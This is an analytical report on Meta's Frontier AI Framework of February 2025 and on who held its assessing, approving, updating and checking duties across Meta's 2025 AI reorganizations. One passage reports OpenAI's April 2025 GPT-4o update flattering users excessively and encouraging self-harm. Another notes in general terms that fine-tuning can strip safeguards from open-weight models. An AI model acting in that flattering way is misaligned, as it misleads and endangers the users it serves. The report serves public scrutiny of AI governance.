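# Who is responsible for Meta's Frontier AI Framework after the 2025 reorganizations

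## Meta's AI groups, open models and safety promises at the start of 2025

Meta Platforms, the American company that owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, also develops general-purpose AI models, the best known being the Llama family of large language models, the kind of system behind chatbots. On 3 February 2025 Meta published the Frontier AI Framework, a policy on the risk that its most advanced models might help someone cause a catastrophe, such as a major cyberattack or an attack with a chemical or biological weapon. The policy set out when Meta would stop developing a model or decline to release it. Meta then reorganized its AI work several times within the year. In the largest reorganization, on 30 June 2025, it gathered its model, product and research teams into one division, Meta Superintelligence Labs, under a new chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang (Goldman, 2025, *Mark Zuckerberg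 overhauled Meta's entire AI org*). In April 2026 Meta replaced the policy with a revised version, the Advanced AI Scaling Framework, and for the first time named the officers responsible for it. Outsiders have to piece together who was responsible for what during the fourteen months in between.

### Open-weight and closed release

A language model is stored as a large file of numbers, called parameters or weights, that are set during training. In a closed release, the developer keeps the file on its own servers and lets people use the model through a product, such as a chat assistant, or a paid interface for programmers. In an open-weight release, the developer publishes the file, so anyone with enough computing power can download, run and modify the model.

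Many companies, including Meta, call their open-weight models "open source". *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) points out that most such releases leave out the training data and training code, so outsiders can use the model but cannot rebuild it. Llama fits this description. *How Mark Zuckerberg has fully rebuilt Meta around Llama* (Goldman, 2024) reports that Meta did not release Llama 2's training data and restricted use by companies with more than 700 million monthly users. In October 2024 the Open Source Initiative, which coined the term, accused Meta of "confusing" users by using it. Nick Clegg, Meta's head of global affairs, dismissed the complaint as a quarrel among purists. The label matters little for safety, because the weights alone are enough to run the model.

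After launching a closed model, a developer can still filter its inputs and outputs, check who its customers are, cut off accounts, and repair or withdraw the model. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, give the example of OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o. Outside evaluators found that the updated model flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI went back to the previous version. OpenAI could not have done the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that people were downloading more than three million times a month from Hugging Face, a public library of AI models. Deleting the file there would not have stopped the copies on other people's machines from working.

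Publishing a model's weights also gives users control over its safeguards. Casper and colleagues judge that the filters supplied with an open-weight model are trivial to switch off. Refusals trained into the model are harder to remove, but users can do it by fine-tuning, which means training the model further on new examples. Enough fine-tuning can undo the safeguards of any model, so a developer can at most make the process laborious. Tse and colleagues add that fine-tuning on harmless data can also weaken safeguards by accident. The developer can release a corrected version, but it helps only those who choose to install it.

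Before Meta chose a wide release for Llama, it had already seen a model spread beyond its control. In February 2023 it offered the first model, then spelled LLaMA, only to researchers who applied for access. The full model leaked online within weeks. Meta filed takedown requests against sites that posted it, but Goldman describes the model still spreading across the forum 4chan and various AI communities. In November 2024 Reuters reported that China's army had built military applications on an early version of Llama.

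The case for publishing weights is a serious one, and Meta made it in the framework itself, where Meta (2025) argued that open release lets outside experts assess its models independently and improves the evaluation of risk. Some safety research does need direct access to a model's parameters. Casper and colleagues credit the release of DeepSeek R1, a Chinese open-weight model, with making independent safety research possible on a system close to the best of its day. Hospitals or law firms can run an open-weight model without sending sensitive data elsewhere, and speakers of languages that commercial developers neglect can adapt one for themselves. Misuse has its limits too: Tse and colleagues note that the largest models take so much computing power and skill to run and fine-tune that the danger there lies mainly with well-resourced actors. (Some of these contributors work at Z.AI, a Chinese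 company that publishes open models, so they have a stake in the question.)

A developer can release a closed model's weights at any time but can never take them back. Tse and colleagues therefore recommend more conservative triggers for concern in the tests before an open-weight release. This also means that whoever approves such a release makes the last decision about the model that the company can enforce.

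### Safety frameworks and the promise made in Seoul

A frontier AI safety framework is a company's published policy on how it will test its most advanced models for severe dangers and what it will do if it finds them. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models for dangerous capabilities, proposed the idea in 2023, and the first company adopted such a policy that September. By March 2025 twelve companies had one, and METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares them.

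Most of the twelve work in roughly the same way. The developer sets thresholds, which are levels of ability at which a model would pose a severe risk, such as by giving real help to someone making a biological weapon. It tests its models against those thresholds and tries to draw out everything they can do, so as not to underestimate them. When a model comes close to a threshold, the developer guards the weights more strictly against theft and adds safeguards to whatever it offers the public. If the safeguards fall short, it holds back the release or stops development. Meta's version has three risk levels (critical, high and moderate), each with its own consequences. Because Meta intends to publish its weights, protecting them from theft is useful only until release.

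METR lists nine components that recur in these policies and found eight of them in Meta's, all but a timetable for the tests. Accountability was among the eight, but METR required only an intention to set up internal and external oversight. Meta met that standard without naming any officer.

Nine months earlier, Meta had promised to write such a policy. At a summit in Seoul on 21 May 2024, the British and South Korean governments announced that sixteen companies, including Meta, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, had agreed to the voluntary *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (UK and Republic of Korea governments, 2024). Each company agreed to publish a safety framework focused on severe risks before the next summit, held in France in February 2025. Each also agreed to set thresholds for intolerable risk, to assess its models against them before release, and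 in the extreme case not to develop or deploy a model at all. The commitments include no penalty for breaking them.

Two of the eight numbered commitments concern who is responsible. In the sixth, companies promise to continually review their internal accountability, which includes "assigning roles, responsibilities and sufficient resources". In the seventh, they promise to be open with the public about how they carry out the first six, except where this would increase risk or reveal commercially sensitive information to a degree disproportionate to the public benefit. A company could argue that it had kept both promises without publishing any names. But the exception would be a poor reason to leave names out, because it is hard to see how naming a responsible officer would increase risk or reveal a trade secret.

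### Who ran AI at Meta

Fundamental AI Research, or FAIR, was Meta's long-running research laboratory. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's founder and chief executive, recruited the computer scientist Yann LeCun to run it in 2013. LeCun stepped down as director in 2018 but remained Meta's chief AI scientist. Joelle Pineau, a professor at McGill University, led FAIR from 2023, according to an Associated Press report in Fortune, *Meta AI research division boss, face of company's 'open-source' approach* (2025). FAIR's researchers made the first LLaMA model.

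Later Llama models came from a newer unit, the generative AI group, which Zuckerberg set up in February 2023 under Ahmad Al-Dahle, a former Apple executive. Varnham O'Regan and Huang, in *The Key People Driving Meta's Generative AI Work*, used internal data to count 551 people in his reporting line. Kahn (2024), in *Mark Zuckerberg just escalated the war for AI talent*, credits the group with Llama 2. Al-Dahle told Goldman in 2024 that his remit was to develop state-of-the-art models and get them into products fast, and Bloomberg's *Airbnb Hires Meta's Head of Generative AI as New Tech Chief* (2026) described him as the former leader of the team behind Llama. Another Bloomberg report, published in the South China Morning Post as *Meta's AI research chief to exit, jolting US$65 billion investment drive*, put Llama under Pineau's laboratory, but the better evidence favors Al-Dahle.

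Meta's product teams used AI in Facebook, Instagram, Messenger, WhatsApp and the advertising business. Meta's AI assistant ran on Llama. At the start of 2025 a single large organization handled both the Llama models and the AI products. Axios' *Meta shuffles AI team to compete with OpenAI and Google* (2025) reported that the chief product officer, Chris Cox, split it in two on 27 May 2025. He put Connor Hayes in charge of AI products, a title that should not be applied to Hayes as of February.

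LeCun, Pineau and Al-Dahle all reported to Cox. In 2022 Meta had broken up its central AI organization and placed FAIR inside Reality Labs Research, part of its virtual and augmented reality division (Meta, 2022). LeCun and Pineau reported to the chief technology officer, Andrew Bosworth, until January 2024, when they moved to Cox, according to PYMNTS's *Meta Pivots AI Focus to Product-Level Progress in Latest Restructuring*. Zuckerberg described that change as bringing Meta's two advanced AI divisions closer together, which is more accurate than Kahn's description of it as a merger, since each division kept its own head. Goldman wrote in November 2024 that all three reported to Cox, and Pineau still did when she announced her departure the following April, so the arrangement almost certainly held on the day Meta published the framework.

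Zuckerberg, who controls about 61% of Meta's voting shares, was above Cox. LeCun told Goldman that Zuckerberg made the final decision when Meta's executives disagreed in 2023 about whether to publish Llama 2. Although it is fairly clear who managed whom, this does not settle who was responsible for the framework, because Meta named none of these people in it.

### Four jobs that make up responsibility

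"Responsible for the framework" could mean several different things, and a company may have given some of them to people and left others with nobody. Four jobs need doing:

- Assessing a model. Someone has to run the tests for dangerous capabilities, judge what the results mean, and estimate the residual risk, which is the risk that remains after the company has added safeguards.
- Approving its release. Someone has to decide, given that assessment, whether the model goes out at all, and whether it goes out as a closed product or as published weights.
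- Keeping the framework up to date. Models gain new abilities and experts change their minds about threats, so someone has to revise the thresholds and publish the new version.
- Checking that people follow it. Someone has to find out whether the tests took place, whether the results reached the person who approved the release, and what happened if they did not.

All four have a basis in the Seoul commitments, which Meta signed. The commitments cover assessment before deployment, a process for deciding whether to deploy, and continuous review of internal governance. They also require each company to follow its own undertakings, which is hard to ensure unless someone checks.

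The jobs are separate because the best person for one may be the wrong person for another. The engineers who trained a model know it best and will do much of the assessing, but they are badly placed to check their own work. An executive with the authority to approve a release may also run the group whose success depends on it. Checking is probably the easiest job to neglect, since a model can ship without it but not without approval. The following sections cover who held each job at each date.

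Reorganizations matter here because duties are assigned to teams and people, and a duty can lapse when the team dissolves or the person leaves. If a policy assigns checks to a risk team and the company then spreads that team's staff among other groups, the checks stop unless someone else takes them over. Inquiries into industrial accidents have found the same weakness. Meta had broken up teams of this kind before. In 2022 it disbanded its Responsible Innovation team, which looked into ethical concerns about its products, according to Fortune (2022), citing a *Wall Street Journal* report. In November 2023 it dispersed its Responsible AI team, mostly into the generative AI group. A spokesperson said that the members would continue to support responsible AI work across the company, according to the Reuters report in The Financial Express, *Meta moves members of its Responsible AI team* (2023).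 The statement did not address who would take over the team's duties, though Meta may have settled that internally. On 1 April 2025, eight weeks after the framework came out, Pineau announced that she would leave at the end of May. She named no successor, and Meta had never said whether she had any duties under the framework.

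## Finding who decides in the February 2025 framework

Meta makes many commitments in the Frontier AI Framework, but it assigns them only to "we", to unspecified experts or to unspecified leaders. It names no officer, committee or department.

### Which text to read

The copy of the framework in AGORA, an online archive of AI policy documents, is labeled "version 1.1", which implies an earlier text. But the change log at the end of Meta's April 2026 revision, the *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, has only one entry for the 2025 policy, "Initial version", dated 3 February 2025. AGORA gives version 1.1 the same date, and in that version Meta still calls the policy its "first iteration".

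Early readers quoted wording that also appears in version 1.1. *Meta's Frontier AI Framework* (2025), published on 6 February by the Center for AI Policy, an American advocacy group, quotes the test for the highest risk level. Tom's Guide's *Meta acknowledges 'critical risk' AI systems that are too dangerous to develop* includes part of the same test. METR's March 2025 comparison quotes the passage on who approves a release. A later edition gives revised version numbers for the policies of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind but none for Meta's. Version 1.1 probably made small corrections soon after publication, but this is a guess. The uncertainty matters little to the question of who decides, because Meta's change log lists the naming of responsible officers as new in April 2026, so the first version is very unlikely to have named them.

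### From plan to release

Meta divides its process into three stages, which it calls anticipate, evaluate and mitigate, and decide.

Before building a model, Meta describes what it expects the model to do, what people will use it for and how much computing power it will need. It then picks a "reference class" of existing models, from Meta or other companies, that should perform about as well. Meta uses this class to guide its choice of tests for the new model. If it expects the model to perform well beyond any available model, Meta commits to running a threat-modelling exercise, in which experts work out how an attacker might use the new model. It also runs these exercises periodically, sometimes with outside experts, to look for dangers it has missed.

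During training, Meta tests an early version of the model for "enabling capabilities", the skills an attacker would need from it. Training continues if the model lacks them; otherwise, Meta runs deeper tests. These can include red teaming, in which testers try to misuse the model, and uplift studies, which compare people who have the model with people who have only existing resources. Meta also assesses and records the dangers, the safeguards and the residual risk. It relies on experts' judgment rather than a fixed set of tests or a numerical pass mark, because it considers the science too immature for either.

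After adding safeguards, Meta reassesses the residual risk. The relevant research or product teams review the result, and a wider group of reviewers joins them "as needed". Then "a leadership team" requests more testing, requires more safeguards or approves the release. The framework does not list refusal as an option, although the leadership team could presumably keep asking for more safeguards.

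### Three risk levels and the word "uniquely"

The framework covers six catastrophic outcomes. Three are cyber outcomes: automated break-ins to well-protected corporate networks, automated discovery and use of unknown software flaws, and large-scale automated fraud. The other three concern chemical and biological weapons. For each outcome Meta wrote one or two threat scenarios, which describe an essential part of the route to catastrophe. It then defined its risk levels by how far a model helps someone to carry out a scenario:

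- Critical: stop development. The model would "uniquely enable" at least one scenario, and Meta cannot mitigate the risk in the way it plans to deploy the model. Only a small number of experts keep access.
- High: do not release. The model gives significant uplift, meaning that it greatly improves an attacker's performance on key tasks, but it does not enable a whole scenario. Only a core research team has access while Meta adds safeguards to bring the risk down to moderate.
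- Moderate: release. The model gives no significant uplift. Security and safeguards depend on the test results and on how Meta plans to release the model.

In the appendix, Meta defines a uniquely enabling model as "an essential controlling factor" in an outcome, meaning the scenario would not occur without that model. Suppose a new Meta model could break into a fully patched corporate network from start to finish, for far less than criminals charge for the service. If no other model could do this, Meta's would uniquely enable the scenario. If a rival already sold a model that could, the break-in could happen without Meta's, which would therefore not count as critical.

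The high level does not clearly apply to that model either, because Meta reserved it for models that give significant uplift without enabling a whole scenario, and this one enables a whole scenario. The comparison group in an uplift study may also use "existing AI models". If Meta's model adds little to what the rival's model already offers, its uplift is small and its level is moderate, which means release. However, the rival keeps control of its model, while Meta would give up control of its own by publishing the weights. A careful assessor could count that difference as uplift, since Meta promised to take the planned form of release into account in its tests, but the definition does not require it.

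When a model is rated critical, Meta pauses development and investigates whether other barriers still stand between the scenario and the catastrophe. If it finds some, it adds them to the framework as new scenarios and reruns its assessments, which can lower the rating to high. A model can also leave the critical level if Meta changes the planned deployment. Meta stops only if it cannot mitigate the risk "in the proposed deployment context", so it could drop a plan to publish the weights, propose a closed product with strict filters, and carry on. That may well be safer, but it means that whether Meta stops depends on a plan that the model's own developers may have drawn up.

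### The table of duties

The table sorts the duties by the four jobs described earlier. Words in quotation marks are Meta's.

| Job | Duty | Holder |
|---|---|---|
| Assessing | Predict the model's abilities and choose its reference class | "we" |
| Assessing | Run threat-modelling exercises | "we", with outside experts "where relevant" |
| Assessing | Carry out the risk assessment | Internal and sometimes outside experts, with "company leaders from multiple disciplines" |
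| Assessing | Judge whether the model has the enabling capabilities | Experts, through "our AI governance process" |
| Assessing | Judge whether uplift is significant | "numerous experts"; "senior-level decision-makers" approve the final assessment |
| Approving | Review the residual risk | Research or product teams, plus "a multidisciplinary team of reviewers as needed" |
| Approving | Approve the release | "a leadership team" |
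| Approving | Stop development at the critical level and decide when to resume | "we" |
| Updating | Revise outcomes, scenarios and thresholds | "we" |
| Checking | Check that staff followed the framework | Nobody; Meta set no such duty |
| Checking | Receive reports of breaches | Nobody; Meta set no such duty |

Meta did not say whether the "senior-level decision-makers" and the "leadership team" are the same people. The judgment about significant uplift determines whether Meta must hold a model back or may release it, so whoever approves that judgment has largely settled the release before the leadership team considers it. If one group makes both decisions, nobody independent reviews its view of the danger. If there are two groups, Meta did not say how they would resolve a disagreement. It also did not exclude executives whose products were waiting for the model.

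The framework is least clear about who must stop development, its most drastic measure. Meta's note on senior-level approval covers only uplift, and the leadership team's listed powers concern release. The framework assigns no one to declare a model critical or to end the pause in development. Meta also did not say who updates the framework, although an update can move a model from critical to high.

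*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) compares twelve such policies with the practices of industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The paper comes from SaferAI, a nonprofit that rates AI companies' risk management. It gives Meta 15% for risk governance, against a median of 20% and a best score of 49%, for Anthropic. Meta received 25% for a management risk committee because it mentioned a leadership team, and nothing for internal audit. It scored 75%, level with the best, for its protocol for deciding whether a model goes ahead. The paper credits the top scorers with making clear "who makes decisions and on what basis". That looks generous to Meta, which explained the basis at length but the "who" in three words. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025) also gives Meta 75% for the decision protocol, with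 10% for defined risk owners and nothing for an executive risk officer. Its criteria match SaferAI's, so its scores are not an independent second opinion.

These scores measure what a company publishes, which may differ from what it does. Meta called the framework "one component of our wider AI governance program", and internal documents may well have assigned every duty in the table. In its public announcement, *Our Approach to Frontier AI* (2025), Meta hoped to "provide insight into our decision-making processes" but again identified no decision-maker.

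A duty given to "a leadership team" is still formally assigned to someone after any reorganization, because every company has leaders. For the same reason, outsiders could not tell whether a particular reorganization had left nobody responsible for it in practice.

### Which models the framework covers

In the framework's introduction, Meta applied it to forthcoming models that "match or exceed" the capabilities of the most advanced ones, but in the appendix it defined frontier AI as models that "exceed" those capabilities. A model that only matches the most advanced ones is therefore covered under the introduction but not the appendix. Meta did not say which passage prevails, or who decides whether a given model falls within the framework.

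Under either wording, the framework does not cover a model slightly behind the best. It therefore does not require Meta to do threat modelling for such a model or assign it a risk level, and it does not bar the model's release, though Meta's other reviews would still apply. Whether Meta had to assess Llama 4 depends partly on this exclusion. Excluding such models would be reasonable if a model's danger depended closely on its general ability, since a weaker model would then add nothing to what people could already do.

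The framework's "most advanced" test may not identify the most dangerous models. A model can trail the leaders overall and still be the best available at chemistry or hacking, and Meta did not say whether "most advanced" means overall or in a dangerous field. A slightly weaker model with published weights may also help an attacker more than a stronger one whose owner watches for misuse. If a rival launches something better during the months of training, Meta's model may drop out of the framework without having become any safer. In April 2026 Meta replaced the definition with criteria based on dangerous capabilities and computing power.

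### Criticisms of the thresholds

The Center for AI Policy credited Meta with admitting that some models may be too dangerous to release, but it thought the thresholds were too narrow. Its main objection was to the word "uniquely". It asked whether a model would still count if another model, or a small group of human experts, could do the same thing. Meta's appendix largely confirms the concern about other models, because a model does not count if the scenario would occur without it. The answer for human experts is less clear, because Meta tied several scenarios to attackers of low or moderate skill, who may not have access to such experts.

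Stelling and colleagues add that relative tests of this kind make companies' standards depend on one another, so if one company releases a dangerous model, the standard falls for the rest. Meta's criteria for choosing outcomes have a similar effect. An outcome must be "net new", meaning that nobody can bring it about on the same terms with existing tools, and Meta reserved the right to remove outcomes that stop meeting its criteria. A rival's reckless release could therefore give Meta grounds to remove an outcome from its list. There are also arguments for relative tests. Holding back a model that adds no danger protects nobody, and Stelling and colleagues cite the argument of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, that fixed thresholds could put careful companies at a disadvantage if competitors go ahead with weaker safeguards.

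Meta said it started from outcomes because capabilities change as the technology develops, while the outcomes worth preventing tend to stay the same. It also wanted to avoid "over-ascribing risk" to a model for having one capability that people can use for good or ill. These are good reasons for the approach, but they don't support the word "uniquely", because a company can start from outcomes and still ask whether its model would be a material part of the cause. Meta did this in 2026, when it kept the outcomes and changed the test to "substantially contribute".

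The Center's second objection is to the requirement that a model have all of the enabling capabilities for a scenario. On its reading, a model that helps with only one important step escapes some of the safeguards. Meta reasoned that each scenario is an essential part of the route to catastrophe, so a model that cannot enable the scenario does not remove the barrier. This reasoning holds if the attacker has only the model, but it is weaker if the attacker can get the missing skill elsewhere. For example, one scenario involves a small, moderately skilled group learning to make a chemical or biological weapon. Meta's examples of enabling capabilities for it include PhD-level proficiency and the ability to summarize science for non-experts, but a group with one trained biologist could do without the summaries.

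The Center somewhat overstates the gap, since a model that helps with one key task can still be rated high risk if the uplift is significant. The reference class gives Meta another reason to run the deeper tests that would reveal such uplift. But whether to run them is a matter of judgment, and Meta again does not name the people who decide.

Meta gave little detail about safeguards. Its examples are fine-tuning, misuse filters and response procedures, checks against sanctions lists, blocks on certain countries, and staged release. Stelling and colleagues found that Meta did not specify which safeguards apply at which risk level. Most of the examples also lose their effectiveness once Meta publishes a model's weights. Meta explicitly promised to test safeguards by attacking them only for models it is not considering for external release. Meta explained that safeguards must fit the test results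 and the type of release. That justifies leaving the final choice open, but Meta could still have set a minimum for each risk level.

The Center also criticized Meta for considering only misuse by people and ignoring what AI agents, systems that act with little supervision, might do on their own. Meta had explained that it wanted to focus on the most urgent outcomes rather than "theoretical risks". Meta added loss of control to the framework in 2026.

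### How far other companies named their deciders

Several companies had been more specific than Meta by March 2025, when METR compared passages from twelve policies. Some of those policies have changed since, so the comparison shows what was normal when Meta wrote its framework.

Anthropic had created the post of Responsible Scaling Officer, who made the final decision on approval together with the chief executive. At OpenAI, a Safety Advisory Group made recommendations, the company's leadership decided, and the board could overrule the leadership. The chief executive of Cohere, a Canadian AI company, had delegated to its chief scientist the final judgment on whether a product was safe. Microsoft gave the decision to the executive officers in charge of its AI governance program, or their delegates. G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi, had a Frontier AI Governance Board and listed its four members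 by post, including the general counsel.

Some companies had also covered the two jobs for which Meta named nobody at all:

- Updating the policy. At Anthropic the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer proposed changes and the board approved them. Microsoft's Chief Responsible AI Officer reviewed any update before the company adopted it. Magic, a start-up that builds coding models, needed its board's approval to raise a threshold.
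- Dealing with breaches. Anthropic's staff could report them anonymously to the Responsible Scaling Officer. G42's governance board investigated reports and took serious cases to the company's executive committee. Microsoft relied on its existing channels for reporting concerns, with protection against retaliation.

Other companies were also vague about who decides. Amazon left the final decision to "senior leadership", though it specified that the senior vice president for the development team, the chief security officer and legal counsel would receive any report that a model had crossed a threshold. Google DeepMind introduced its three councils with "such as", presenting them only as examples, and Stelling and colleagues found that it later replaced them with an "appropriate governance function". METR found no accountability provisions in the policies of xAI and Nvidia.

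Nearly all of these companies named posts or bodies, not individuals, which let outsiders ask who filled a post and notice when it fell vacant. Naming them did not guarantee good decisions. OpenAI's leadership, for instance, could act without its advisory group. METR also cautions that some companies may cover accountability in separate policies, and Meta may have been one of them. If so, the names were not public when the reorganizations began.

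## Dating the reorganizations and what each one moved

Meta moved the work of training its largest models three times in 2025. In February the generative AI group, under Ahmad Al-Dahle, did this work. On 27 May Meta split that group and gave the work to a new unit, AGI Foundations (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that matches people at most tasks). On 30 June it placed AGI Foundations inside Meta Superintelligence Labs. On 19 August Alexandr Wang, the head of that division, dissolved the unit and put a new group, TBD Lab, in charge of the largest models. Under the framework, the relevant research or product teams reviewed a model's residual risk, so each move could change who reviewed the models. Outsiders can date the moves fairly well, but it is much harder for them to find out what happened to the people who tested the models.

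### How far to trust each kind of report

Meta announced few of these changes publicly. Most of the evidence comes from leaked memos and reporters' anonymous sources.

In July 2025 Zuckerberg wrote on Threads that Shengjia Zhao, a researcher who had worked on the original ChatGPT and had come from OpenAI the month before, would be chief scientist of Meta Superintelligence Labs. *Meta says OpenAI hire is superintelligence group chief scientist* (Wagner, 2025) quotes the post. It also reports, from one unnamed source, that Yann LeCun would stay on as FAIR's chief scientist and report to Wang. The claim held up, since Wang listed LeCun among the people reporting to him a month later. In July, though, Zhao's appointment was certain because Zuckerberg had announced it under his own name, while LeCun's new manager was only probable.

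Wang set out the August reorganization in an email to staff, which Business Insider published. Meta did not respond when Fortune asked it to confirm the contents (Goldman, 2025, *Meta wants to speed its race to 'superintelligence'*). The email is still strong evidence, because Bloomberg also quoted from it and the groups that lost staff in October were the ones Wang had described (AP, 2025, *Meta cutting 600 AI jobs even as it continues to hire more*). A memo like this is reliable on who heads what, because thousands of employees would notice a mistake at once. It is less reliable on the reasons for the changes, since its author wants to keep the staff's support.

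Reporters also read the same memo differently. Goldman wrote that Zhao would lead the research team and report to Wang like the other group leaders. Glover (2025), in *Meta Is Shaking Up Its AI Division Again. Now What?*, wrote that Wang would run TBD Lab himself and that Zhao was the only senior figure whose manager Wang did not mention. Wagner had already written that Zhao reported to Wang, and Bloomberg also said Wang led TBD Lab, so Wang most likely ran the lab with Zhao as his chief scientist.

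On 15 August, The Information, a technology news site, cited unnamed sources in reporting that Meta would divide the new division into four groups. Reuters' *Meta plans fourth AI restructuring in six months, report says* (2025) repeated the report but said Reuters could not verify it. Wang's email announcing the plan four days later confirmed all four groups. However, a company can still drop a plan that sources have described accurately. A year later, Shanklin's *Meta reportedly abandoned an AI-focused restructuring plan* (2026) described a further reorganization, with thousands of layoffs, that Meta had reportedly given up.

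Motives are the weakest part of the coverage. According to NDTV's *New AI Venture Doesn't Scale Back Alexandr Wang's Role*, LeCun quit in November 2025 instead of reporting to Wang. That cannot be quite right, because he had probably been reporting to Wang for about four months by then. Wang may well have been part of the reason, though. In *Ex-Meta AI Chief Slams New Boss as 'Young' and 'Inexperienced'*, Small (2026) relays a Financial Times interview in which LeCun described Wang in those words.

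### Three reorganizations or four

In August 2025 Reuters, citing The Information, called the coming change Meta's fourth AI overhaul in six months. ETCentric's *Meta Superintelligence Labs Continues to Restructure Groups*, a summary of reports by Bloomberg and the *New York Times*, calls it the third in three months. None of these writers listed the changes they counted.

The reorganizations of 27 May, 30 June and 19 August make three within three months. A count of four has to include an earlier or smaller change, such as Joelle Pineau's announcement in April that she was leaving FAIR or Zhao's appointment in July, though neither changed the boundaries of a group. Glover also gives four and quotes a consultant, Cat Valverde, who uses the same number, but both may be repeating The Information's figure. If so, the count of four comes from a few anonymous people.

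The number of reorganizations matters less here than it did to the business press, because appointing one executive can change who approves a model's release without anyone calling it a reorganization, while a large reshuffle of product teams may leave that decision with the same people.

### What changed in 2025

| Date | What moved | Who gained or lost charge | Who reported it | Did Meta confirm it? |
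|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 April | Pineau announced that she would leave FAIR at the end of May | Pineau gave up FAIR; Rob Fergus was running it by August | Associated Press and Bloomberg; Glover on Fergus | Pineau announced it herself |
| 27 May | The generative AI organization split into AI products and AGI Foundations | Connor Hayes took AI products; Amir Frenkel headed AGI Foundations | Axios; Glover on Frenkel | Indirectly: Wang's August email dissolved AGI Foundations |
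| 30 June | AGI Foundations, AI products and FAIR joined Meta Superintelligence Labs, along with a new lab | Wang gained all of them, with Nat Friedman as his partner; Chris Cox lost them | Goldman, from Zuckerberg's leaked memo | Yes, in Zuckerberg's later public remarks |
| By 26 July | Meta filled the post of chief scientist of the division | Zhao gained it; LeCun kept his title at FAIR | Wagner | Yes, in Zuckerberg's post on Threads |
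| 19 August | The division became four groups: TBD Lab, FAIR, products and applied research, and infrastructure | Wang took TBD Lab; Friedman took products; Fergus and LeCun kept FAIR; Aparna Ramani and Frenkel took infrastructure | Reuters on the plan; Glover, Goldman and ETCentric on the email | Not the email; a spokesperson did discuss the hiring freeze that came with it |
| 22 October | About 600 jobs went in FAIR, product and infrastructure; TBD Lab lost none | No reported change among the group heads | Axios, then AP | Yes |
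| November | LeCun resigned | FAIR lost its chief scientist | NDTV; Small | LeCun discussed it himself |

None of the reporters named in the table, in covering any of the seven changes, mentions the people who tested Meta's models for dangerous capabilities, so the coverage doesn't show who they were, which group they worked in or whether they moved. This is only weak evidence that anything went wrong, because the reporters were following famous researchers and nine-figure pay packages. The analysts whom Goldman and Glover interviewed argued about whether the reorganizations would help Meta catch up with OpenAI and Google, and nobody quoted in either article raised safety testing.

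In spring 2025, Pineau's departure left FAIR without a named head in the same weeks that Llama 4 disappointed its users. Glover says the models "landed with a thud" in April. LeCun later told the Financial Times that people accused the Llama team of fudging benchmark test results, and that Zuckerberg then "basically sidelined the entire GenAI organization".

*Como um jovem de 28 anos conquistou Zuckerberg* (2026), an article in the Brazilian business magazine Exame, retells a story that Zuckerberg and Wang told on a podcast in October 2026. In April 2025 Zuckerberg, unhappy with Llama, sent Wang, who was then outside Meta, a WhatsApp message asking to talk. They spoke for about 44 minutes, and two days later Wang sent him a memo saying that in his place he would gather a small team of exceptional people and let them rebuild the work. The story flatters both men and they told it eighteen months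 later, but they were the only two people on the call. If it is accurate, the plan that became Meta Superintelligence Labs had begun before the May split, which might explain why that arrangement lasted only five weeks.

Wang joined Meta in June 2025 through a deal in which Meta paid $14.3 billion for 49% of his company, Scale AI, which prepares the data that other companies use to train AI models. According to Exame, he stopped running Scale but kept a seat on its board. He had never led the training of a leading model. Goldman pointed out that month that Meta had put someone who was not a computer scientist in charge of all its AI work, and expected some Meta researchers to resent it.

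In his memo of 30 June, Zuckerberg introduced Friedman, a former chief executive of GitHub, as Wang's partner in leading the division. He also named eleven researchers who had joined from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The Decoder's *Meta founds Superintelligence Labs with top acquisitions from OpenAI and Google* lists them, and the earlier work it describes is all model-building. Daniel Gross, who had run the start-up Safe Superintelligence, also joined the leadership to work with Friedman on products.

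The most important effect for the framework was on Cox, to whom LeCun, Pineau and Al-Dahle had all reported when Meta published the policy. If "a leadership team" in February meant the chief product officer and the people under him, that team had lost control of the models by July. If it meant a committee of senior executives, the committee may have continued with Wang as a new member. Meta did not say which it meant, and no reporter quoted here asked.

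Wang explained the August reorganization by saying Meta had to organize around "research, product and infra", according to ETCentric, which drew on Bloomberg. None of the four groups had safety or risk in its name, and no report describes any of them as responsible for either. Each might have had its own assessors, or a team outside the division might have done the testing.

FAIR had worked much like an academic laboratory, but Wang now wanted it to feed its research directly into TBD Lab's training runs. That gave FAIR a stake in the next model and made it a less natural place to find reviewers, though no report shows that Meta had ever drawn reviewers from it.

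The breakup of AGI Foundations matters more. Glover reports that Wang sent its staff to the product, infrastructure and FAIR groups and did not mention TBD Lab as a destination. These staff had continued the Llama line, so anyone among them who knew how Meta had applied the framework to a model was apparently not going to the group that would train the next one. Meta could have arranged a handover, or the assessors may never have belonged to AGI Foundations. But a duty could most easily have lapsed at this point, twelve weeks after Meta created the unit. None of these accounts lists Al-Dahle among the heads of the four groups, and Airbnb later hired him.

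Around the same time, Meta froze hiring in the division. Glover, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, says the freeze covered outside recruits and transfers from elsewhere in Meta, unless Wang personally approved them. A Meta spokesperson described it as "basic organizational planning". During the freeze, a manager would have needed Wang's permission to replace a departing assessor with someone from outside the division.

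Friedman also lost standing in August. Zuckerberg had presented him in June as a partner in leading the division, but under the new structure he reported to Wang, as did the heads of FAIR and infrastructure. By the end of the summer, Wang managed the group that trained Meta's largest models, the group that turned them into products, and the researchers who might have given a second opinion on them. That made it easier to guess who would be accountable for a release, but it left nobody in the division outside Wang's chain of command to disagree with him.

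### Wang's memo on the October cuts

Axios first reported the cuts on 22 October 2025, and Meta confirmed them the same day. They affected about 600 people in FAIR, the product teams and the infrastructure teams. TBD Lab had no cuts and kept recruiting. AP, citing Axios, reported that Wang encouraged the people affected to apply for other jobs at Meta and expected most of them to find one. Meta also cut jobs that month in its risk department, which reviews products and is separate from the groups that build models.

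Wang explained the cuts in a memo to staff, quoted in Bloomberg's *Meta Cutting Roughly 600 AI Jobs as Company Aims to Move Faster* (2025). He wrote that with a smaller team, "fewer conversations will be required to make a decision", and each person would be "more load-bearing" and have more scope.

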